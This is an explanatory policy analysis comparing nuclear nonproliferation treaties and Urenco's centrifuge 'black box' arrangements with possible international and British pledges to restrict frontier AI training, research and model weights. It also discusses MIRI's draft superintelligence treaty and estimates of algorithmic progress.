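On 28 November 1957 the French, Italian and West German defence ministers signed a secret protocol that opened the way to atomic military cooperation, as Moretti recounts in *A Never-Ending Story* (2017). In January 1958 the Italian minister told American diplomats that each country wanted a small stockpile of warheads by 1963. On 8 April the three ministers agreed to share the cost of a French enrichment plant. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the form that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Reactors usually need a few per cent and bombs around 90%.

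Italian officials then agreed to contribute about 10 billion lire a year in return for 60 kilograms of uranium enriched to 95%. Nuclear inspectors use 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as a rough measure of what one bomb requires, so Italy would have received enough for two bombs.

The plan was consistent with the wording of the 1954 pledge, because the plant would be in France while West Germany supplied money and engineers. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive, the heads of the CIA and the US Atomic Energy Commission told President Kennedy in May 1963 that France might have seen German help with the plant as a way around Adenauer's commitment. They had no proof that the two countries were using the plant this way. The Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question* reports that State Department analysts found no evidence of a secret joint weapons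 programme. West Germany denied any intention of helping France with its bomb.

By then the three-country nuclear project had been over for years. Charles de Gaulle ended it immediately after returning to power in France in June 1958, according to CVCE (1997). Moretti thinks the project was already weak, since Italy was short of money and American weapons were more advanced. Italy may never have wanted a European bomb very much. Nuti (2011), in *Italy's Nuclear Choices*, argues that the Italian government joined mainly to press Washington to share American weapons.

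The Wilson Center Digital Archive's summary of a later document, the *Ministry of Defense Memorandum to the Minister of Defense Andreotti* (1960), seems to contradict this account. It describes the three countries as still developing "co-owned nuclear weapons". The summary probably exaggerates. Moretti found that the countries were by then working mostly on conventional weapons, though some of the missiles they discussed could have carried nuclear warheads.

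The 1954 promise does not seem to have deterred any of the three governments from holding these talks. De Gaulle ended them because he did not want to share French atomic weapons with anyone.

### What later treaties added

American officials also worried that Adenauer's successors might not keep his promise, which made a binding treaty more attractive. The result was the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. In Article II, as printed in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1969), states without nuclear weapons promise not to receive them, or control over them, "directly, or indirectly" from anyone. They also promise not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, and not to seek or receive help in making them. The article has no territorial limit. West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975.

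In the 1990 treaty that settled the terms of reunification, the two German states renounced making, possessing or controlling nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and confirmed that the NPT would bind the united country.

| What a state might do | 1954 declaration | NPT Article II | 1990 undertaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a bomb at home | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Make its own bomb in another country | Not clearly banned | Banned | Banned |
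| Receive a bomb from an ally | Subject only to limits on stocks | Banned | Banned |
| Take control of an ally's bomb | Not covered | Banned | Banned |
| Receive help to make a bomb | Not covered | Banned | Banned through the NPT |
| Help an ally make a bomb that the ally keeps | Not clearly banned | Not clearly banned | Not clearly banned |
| Enrich uranium for reactors | Allowed | Allowed, with inspections | Allowed |

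The word "control" is useful because it distinguishes taking part from deciding. German forces are due to join French nuclear exercises, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Bundeswehr will take part in French nuclear exercises*. This presumably doesn't break Germany's promises as long as only France can order the use of French warheads.

The 1990 undertaking is also harder to leave than the NPT, which a state can quit with three months' notice, because the 1990 treaty has no withdrawal clause. The 1954 protocol proved less durable: the UK Parliament's *Protocol No.III on the Control of Armaments* (1954) lists Belgium and France as having denounced it in 2010.

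Article II restricts the help a non-nuclear state receives but does not clearly stop it from helping a nuclear-armed ally build weapons. This gap matters most for an overseas office. Google DeepMind's London researchers are in a similar position when they contribute to a model that Alphabet controls from California. If Britain copied Article II into an AI pledge, it would promise not to accept help with a frontier model of its own, but the London researchers could probably keep contributing to Alphabet's.

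### Hosting a plant without its design

Enrichment is the other large gap, because the NPT lets a state run machines that could make bomb material as long as it uses them for peaceful purposes and accepts inspections. Urenco came out of the Treaty of Almelo, which West Germany, Britain and the Netherlands signed in March 1970 to develop one such machine together, the gas centrifuge. The centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier atoms collect near the wall. Each centrifuge separates only a little, so operators connect thousands of them in groups called cascades.

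Urenco's plant at Eunice, New Mexico, shows what is at stake. It can perform 4,300 tonnes of separative work a year, the industry's measure of enrichment, according to Urenco. Enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5.8 tonnes, so in principle the plant has the capacity for

4,300 ÷ 5.8 ≈ 740 bombs a year.

The three governments were therefore cautious about letting the technology leave their territory. The 1992 Treaty of Washington applied Almelo's conditions to the American plant, and the 2005 Treaty of Cardiff brought in France, according to Urenco's *Annual Report 2022*. A 2011 agreement covers any additional American plants.

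Under the Cardiff treaty, a separate firm, Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), designs and makes the centrifuges. The French nuclear company Areva bought half of ETC, and Urenco kept the other half, according to Enerzine's *Areva et Urenco créent l'entreprise commune ETC*. Areva and Urenco both buy centrifuges from ETC and compete to sell enriched uranium. Specialists call this a "black box" arrangement because the operator controls what goes in and receives what comes out without learning how the centrifuge works.

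The treaty (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Agreement between the Governments of the United Kingdom of Great Britain*, 2007) requires governments to ensure that shareholders do not gain access to classified information because of their shares. Areva could therefore own half of ETC without any right to see its designs. Urenco owns the New Mexico plant, and its subsidiary Louisiana Energy Services holds the operating licence. The subsidiary's name comes from an earlier plan to build in Louisiana, according to Power Magazine. The American regulator, the NRC, issued the licence in 2006, according to its *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Facility Licensing*.

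The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America* (2012) sets the rules for additional American plants. Anyone who handles classified information needs clearance from their own government and approval from the American regulator or the four European governments' joint agency. People from other countries need consent from all five governments to see the most sensitive data that a plant generates in the United States.

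Both agreements treat information built into centrifuge parts as classified, so a technician who opened a centrifuge to repair it would also need clearance. ETC makes the centrifuges, so it would be the obvious choice to repair them. The plant's own staff of more than 350 at Eunice can run the pipes, pumps and uranium containers around them.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can check a plant without knowing its design. They weigh and sample the uranium that enters and leaves, and can visit the cascade halls at short notice to look for changes in the pipework. France must keep its plant under IAEA inspection. The 2011 agreement requires less of the United States, which only has to add new plants to a list of those the agency may choose to inspect.

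The Cardiff treaty also requires governments to help pass on to ETC any centrifuge technology that operators develop at plants using ETC's machines, such as a better way to run a cascade. Governments must also offer ETC any new commercial research project on centrifuges before pursuing it elsewhere.

Some evidence suggests that the arrangement works. The United States has hosted Urenco's plant since 2010, yet it is paying the engineering company BWXT $1.5 billion under a contract to develop enrichment for defence, according to the American Nuclear Society's *BWXT's Centrifuge Manufacturing Development Facility opens in Oak Ridge* (2026). A pilot plant in Tennessee will later produce highly enriched uranium for naval reactors. The most likely explanation is that Urenco's machines are for peaceful use only, though the government may also want a supplier it fully controls. Either way, hosting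 the plant for 16 years did not give the United States a centrifuge it could use for defence. The contract also shows that a rich state with good engineers can eventually build its own centrifuges.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The data centres in Thailand that serve encrypted foreign models already resemble a black box, because a foreign company keeps both the key and the know-how. Chips also resemble centrifuges in that a frontier cluster needs thousands of them, only a few companies can make the best ones, and an inspector can count them.

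The AI version is more secure in one respect. If the United States seized the Eunice plant, the plant's staff could probably keep the centrifuges spinning, but Thailand could not run a seized model without the key. The foreign company could also stop supplying new versions, and a model goes out of date much faster than a centrifuge.

But inspectors would lose their most useful check, which is that uranium has to add up. A plant that makes one kilogram of 4.5% reactor fuel might take in 9.2 kilograms of natural uranium and leave 8.2 kilograms of waste at 0.25%. The uranium-235 on each side should match:

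65.5 grams in = 45 grams in the fuel + 20.5 grams in the waste.

If ten grams of nuclear material are missing, inspectors know to look for them. Copying a weights file leaves nothing missing, because the original is still there. Even a perfect count of the chips would not show whether someone had copied the file.

Someone can copy centrifuge drawings too, as A.Q. Khan did in the 1970s, but a drawing is closer to a training recipe than to a finished model. Its holder still has to find special materials, make very precise parts and assemble thousands of machines, which gives the state that lost the design years in which to obstruct the factory. The holder of readable weights needs only enough chips to run them, so a black box for weights depends almost entirely on preventing the first copy.

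Skills are harder to compare. Governments can seal centrifuges in a box, but ETC's know-how is also in its engineers' heads, just as AI know-how is in researchers' heads. The Cardiff treaty explicitly includes "know-how" in its definition of centrifuge technology. Secrecy laws help stop engineers from passing it on, and so does the small number of employers, since an engineer who leaves ETC has few other places where she could lawfully design centrifuges.

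An AI researcher has far more choice, as Mistral's founders showed. To reproduce ETC's position in AI, governments would have to classify training methods and steer commercial research towards one approved company. That would be much more intrusive than inspecting data centres, and the rules would have to cover people who had already learned the methods.

The black box is therefore a reasonable model for a state that wants to use foreign AI while remaining unable to make its own, such as Malaysia, which has data centres but few people who could train a frontier model. Britain would find it much harder to adopt, because researchers in London already know what the arrangement is meant to keep secret.

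## What draft AI agreements would have a state give up

A state with many AI researchers, such as Britain, would have to make promises about their work as well as about the machines on its territory. The most detailed draft of such promises is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It proposes a treaty of 15 articles to stop progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues fear such AI would cause human extinction, and argue that even a 10% chance of this would justify a halt.

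The United States and China would lead the coalition and try to bring in every other state. No state is known to have made a pledge of this kind. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

### Training, chips and research

The draft sorts training runs by size.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free, with no report |
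| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model older than the treaty | Banned |

A developer could have repeated Meta's largest LLaMA run of 2023 with approval, but not DeepSeek-V3's, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Grok 4's run used 500 times the compute the limit allows.

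To enforce these limits, member states would have to find most of the world's AI chips. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have 120 days to move it to a declared and monitored building. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small group could not easily carry out a banned run in secret. Owners would keep title to their chips and could keep using them to run existing models. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

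The treaty would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, helps developers split a training run across scattered sites, or leads to better AI chips. Laboratories could still work on applications such as medical diagnosis. Member states would promise not to help with prohibited research, and the draft lists funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing as forms of help.

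This part of the draft relies on monitoring researchers, because inspectors cannot count ideas. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and station auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this feasible. They cite a centre established in 1994 that kept former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs so they would be less tempted to sell their skills.

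Members would also have to protect whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum. If the United States and China both called for an inspection of a suspicious site, the host state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

The draft treaty covers clusters, research ideas and know-how, and it lets inspectors examine the data for larger training runs. It restricts existing model weights much less. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. The treaty would let people keep using these models but stop them from doing much further training on them, and it would not change legal ownership.

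### Whom the draft binds

Each member promises to prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions". The training limits apply to the state and to "any entity within its jurisdiction". The draft does not define jurisdiction. International law generally lets a state regulate its companies and citizens abroad, so Britain could apply the treaty to a British engineer in California, but the draft does not clearly require it to. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as a model for several of the draft's articles, does require members to apply their criminal law to their own nationals anywhere.

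This gap would matter a lot if Britain made the promise alone, but hardly at all if every state joined, because the engineer would then be under equally strict American rules.

The MIRI draft's commentary on its research article discusses a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each state would have to stop the part of the work within its own jurisdiction. If a Google researcher in London started a banned run on chips in Texas, Britain would have to stop the researcher, and the United States would have to stop the company and the data centre. The draft would cover the AI equivalent of West German help for a plant in France, which the 1954 declaration did not clearly cover.

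The ban on assistance applies to member states' own actions, while the rule for private parties covers prohibited research. A British investor who paid for such research in a non-member state might therefore argue that neither applied. The commentary suggests that the drafters meant to cover this case, but a final text would need to do so explicitly.

### Whether limiting chips is enough

A narrower treaty could limit training and chips but leave research free. The American Diffusion rule took a similar approach when it added model weights to the control list but not research ideas. The practical case for such a treaty is strong because inspectors can count chips and would not need to read private code or question scientists. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, also makes around 90% of the most advanced chips.

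A research ban would also restrict what people may teach and publish, which could be illegal in some countries. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether this kind of secrecy violates the right to free speech.

The main argument for restricting research is that better methods let a developer do more with the same amount of computing. GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 20 times the draft's limit. Scher and colleagues assume that methods improve 3 times a year, a rate they take from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). The time a capped run would need to catch up with GPT-4 is then

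log 20 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.7 years.

If methods improved sixfold each year, it would take about 1.7 years. The next table includes faster rates and the same calculation for Grok 4.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Years to match GPT-4 | Years to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 6 times | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 10 times | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 60 times | 0.7 | 1.5 |

The true rate is very uncertain. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports estimates from 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, and calls the method behind them quite unreliable.

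These periods start from the methods each model used, and GPT-4's methods date from 2022. If methods improved threefold each year, a capped run would have caught up with GPT-4 in about 2025. DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December 2024, roughly fits this. It used about a seventh of GPT-4's computing and generally scores higher. The column for Grok 4, which came out in 2025, is therefore a better guide to what a cap adopted now would achieve. It suggests that the cap alone would hold developers below Grok 4's level until between 2027 and 2031.

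Governments could respond by lowering the cap, but they would have to cut it by two-thirds every year to offset a threefold annual improvement in methods. After five years the cap would be about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in three days. Inspectors would then have to look for very small clusters, and eventually for powerful home computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise concludes that monitoring would have to cover a growing amount of computing, or a large amount from the start. It adds that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. Together with better methods, this cuts the cost of reaching a given capability almost fourfold a year.

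### Whether small runs would improve as fast

The calculation assumes that a small run benefits as much from better methods as a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found evidence against this. Earlier research had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern improvements from a small model and measured how much more computing it then needed. The improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain, and they estimate that the untested ones gave less than another tenfold, so the total gain at small scale was below 100-fold.

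Most of the other gains seem to depend on size. The team compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. For the larger runs of 2017, the team projected that it would need about 77 times as much. The other big gain came from better dividing a given amount of computing between a model's size and its training data, the subject of the DeepMind study that Mistral's Arthur Mensch co-authored.

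If the 100-fold small-scale improvement had built up evenly over 11 years, methods would have improved by a factor of only about 1.5 a year. At that rate, a capped run would need seven years to catch up with GPT-4, rather than 2.7.

This is probably too slow for runs close to the cap. The largest models in these experiments had only 29 million parameters. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP could train a model more than a thousand times as large, which would benefit from many of the gains that tiny models don't get. The finding is better evidence that home computers will take longer to become dangerous than a steady threefold gain each year implies.

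Work by Gundlach and colleagues also strengthens the case for limiting only chips. They suggest that AI methods improved quickly partly because developers kept using more computing. If so, a cap on chips would also slow improvements in methods, because researchers could not try out ideas that help only in very large training runs.

But many improvements do not need a large cluster. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study by Barnett, which found that developers had created around half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. A limit on chips alone might delay dangerous models for several years, but it is much less likely to hold for the decades that MIRI thinks a halt might need.

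What a treaty covers also determines which states give something up. A treaty on chips alone would restrict Malaysia heavily and Google DeepMind's London office very little, while limits on research would do the opposite.

### How to check a research ban

Scher lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing prohibited research. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways to find secret projects. A government could pay informants. The US financial regulator already gives its informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

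Scher prefers automatic checks for known laboratories. An AI system could read all of a laboratory's code and tell inspectors only about possible violations, which would protect trade secrets better than human review would. Inspectors could also look for unfamiliar methods in the code for any large training run, which would make it hard for a team to use a secret discovery on a monitored cluster.

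The hardest case is a secret data centre. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world. He guesses that a legal ban would still reduce frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, because most people and investors obey the law. He calls this estimate speculative.

Checks on researchers would also become less useful as AI does more of the research. The draft treaty lets people use existing models freely, partly because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to contribute much to building better ones. Anthropic's figures for Claude's share of its research suggest that models now can. A treaty signed now might therefore have to monitor the use of models as well as their training, which would be far more intrusive.

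Barnett argues that states should prevent the training of dangerous models, because a promise to destroy the weights afterwards would be almost impossible to check. Training software makes many copies of the weights as it runs, and the developer could have hidden another one, so a state that deleted a model might be unable to prove it. Barnett also warns that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate.

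Barnett and Scher both work at MIRI, so the most detailed arguments for research limits come from one institute with a firm view of the danger. But Scher also writes that governments could misuse these checks for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and he is unsure how well they would work.

### Access to AI in return for restraint

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers non-nuclear states help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for giving up nuclear weapons. The MIRI draft contains a similar bargain. Only coalition members could own or operate AI chips that might help build superintelligence, and sellers would normally have to refuse orders from outside the coalition. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could also stop outsiders from renting chips or using models over the internet.

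This would be a strong incentive for a country with few chips of its own. Leaving would be harder than joining. A state that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and then send its clusters out of the country or destroy them. If it later tried to build superintelligence, members could attack its data centres as a last resort.

The bargain has two weaknesses for Britain. The draft offers access to chips but does not guarantee access to models. A company could still refuse to serve British customers, and the American government could still order it to refuse, as it did with Anthropic's two best models in June 2026. The draft also puts only the United States and China on the council that runs the treaty, though others might join later. Those two countries could change the limits without British consent.

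A British pledge would be easier to defend at home if it came with a contract for access to models and a notice period for ending it. The 2025 memorandum with Google DeepMind has neither feature, since it is not legally binding.

### A British pledge in four wordings

Britain could also make a pledge without waiting for a treaty. The four short pledges below are hypothetical examples written for this reference, not a published proposal, and each is followed by the effect it would have on Google DeepMind's London office. "Frontier" and "large" here mean more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

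**"No large training run will take place in Britain."** This pledge would have Britain give up little today, because there is no public evidence that Google trains Gemini there, but Britain would lose the chance to host such runs later. Engineers in London could still start runs on American servers, just as Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion abroad. The phrase "in its territory" had the same weakness in 1954. The pledge would also need to cover runs spread over several countries, or a company could do a tenth of the work in Britain and claim that the run took place elsewhere.

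A pledge that "no company registered in Britain may train a frontier model" would hurt independent British firms most and barely affect Alphabet, which owns the largest foreign laboratory. Alphabet could probably comply by changing some contracts. Its British company, DeepMind Technologies, already works as a contractor, so Google LLC could be the official developer of every model. A British start-up with no foreign parent would have to stay small or register abroad.

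**"Nobody in Britain may assist in training a frontier model."** This pledge would cover the people in Alphabet's London office who write training code, design experiments, prepare data or advise on the next model, whoever employs them. Alphabet would lose their work until they moved abroad or it replaced them.

Britain would bear most of the lasting harm. Many researchers would leave and take their know-how with them. The word "assist" could also cover a university lecturer, a chip designer at Arm in Cambridge or an official at the AI Security Institute who tells a developer about a flaw. The pledge would need exceptions for at least some of them. If it also covered British citizens abroad, it could still bind a British engineer who moved to Mountain View, but not a French colleague who moved there from the same office.

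A pledge that no frontier weights may enter Britain would stop cloud companies from serving frontier models from British data centres, and British firms from downloading open-weight models such as Kimi K3. Hospitals and the armed forces might suffer most, since they often need to keep their data in the country. But people in Britain could still send questions to a model in Ireland, and London researchers could still work on Gemini remotely. Banning remote use too would deprive the whole economy of the best models, and it still would not stop anyone in London from inventing a better training method and sending it to California.

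| | No large run here | No British company may train | Nobody here may assist | No weights may enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | No | Only for British firms' own runs | Yes, when preparing it for a run | No |
| Research ideas | No | Only for British firms' own runs | Yes, for new work | No |
| Pretraining know-how | No | Only for British firms' own runs | Yes, until people leave | No |
| Training cluster | Yes, for large runs | Partly; foreign firms may still train here | Yes, if hosting counts as assisting | No |
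| Model weights | No | Partly; British firms may still buy or download them | Partly; no help to make new ones | Yes, for copies in Britain |
| Legal ownership | No | Partly; British firms may still buy a model | No | No |
| Decision authority | No | Only within British firms | Yes, if someone exercises it from Britain | No |
| Cost to Britain | Low now; lost data-centre business later | Independent developers | Most frontier researchers and their work | Open-weight models and local services |
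| What Alphabet keeps | Everything, including the London team | Everything, after new contracts | Clusters, weights, title, control, past work and staff who move | Everything, though it must serve Britain from abroad |

None of the four would stop Alphabet from training the next Gemini, and only the ban on assistance would make it noticeably harder. That ban would also be the most expensive for Britain and the hardest to reverse, because the government could not quickly bring back a research team after lifting the ban.

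The benefit to the rest of the world might be small if Britain acted alone. Scher and colleagues think that even a pause by the United States might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

### What Britain could rebuild with partners

A state that gave up its own frontier AI might later try to recover it with allies. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) set out how this could work in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo from researchers at Oxford and elsewhere, though they do not discuss restraint pledges. (The first author is not the Abecassis who worked on the MIRI draft.) They argue that "bridge powers", countries that have real strength in AI but cannot stay at the frontier alone, should pool their resources because they would otherwise depend on American or Chinese models.

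Computing would be the main obstacle. By the memo's count, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of about 79,000 H100s in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. The count comes from Epoch AI's database and probably misses some clusters. The six countries' total was slightly less than the computing power of the single cluster that ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take about six months, even if the six governments used every chip for nothing else.

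New sites would help, and the European Union plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, or about $2.1 billion for each of ten equal partners. They warn that such projections are unreliable. This one looks low because OpenAI's Abilene site already costs more, although the Abilene figure includes construction as well as chips.

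The memo's assessment of people is more optimistic. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. Many therefore have ties to possible partners, but some have lived in California for years and may not want to leave. The founders of Mistral show that people from American-owned laboratories can build a capable developer in three years, though not yet one at the frontier.

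Most training data is already public, so partners would mainly share the cost of expert labelling and combine private datasets. They could also share research findings regularly. Members could receive equal licences or licences based on each member's contribution, and the agreement would have to protect trade secrets as well as patents. A member could then obtain the weights and a legal right to use them without training a model in its own country.

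Two of the imagined British pledges would allow such a partnership. If Britain had banned only large runs on its territory, it could pay for a cluster in France and send its researchers to work there, much as West Germany planned to do with enrichment in 1958. If it had banned only training by British companies, the partners could register their joint company in Paris. In either case Britain could help build a frontier model and use it without breaking its pledge. The ban on assistance would stop British residents from working on the model, and the ban on weights would keep the finished model out of the country.

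The United States might still be able to stop the project. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that the partners would in practice need American chips, and reducing that dependence would require large investments in their own chip-making.
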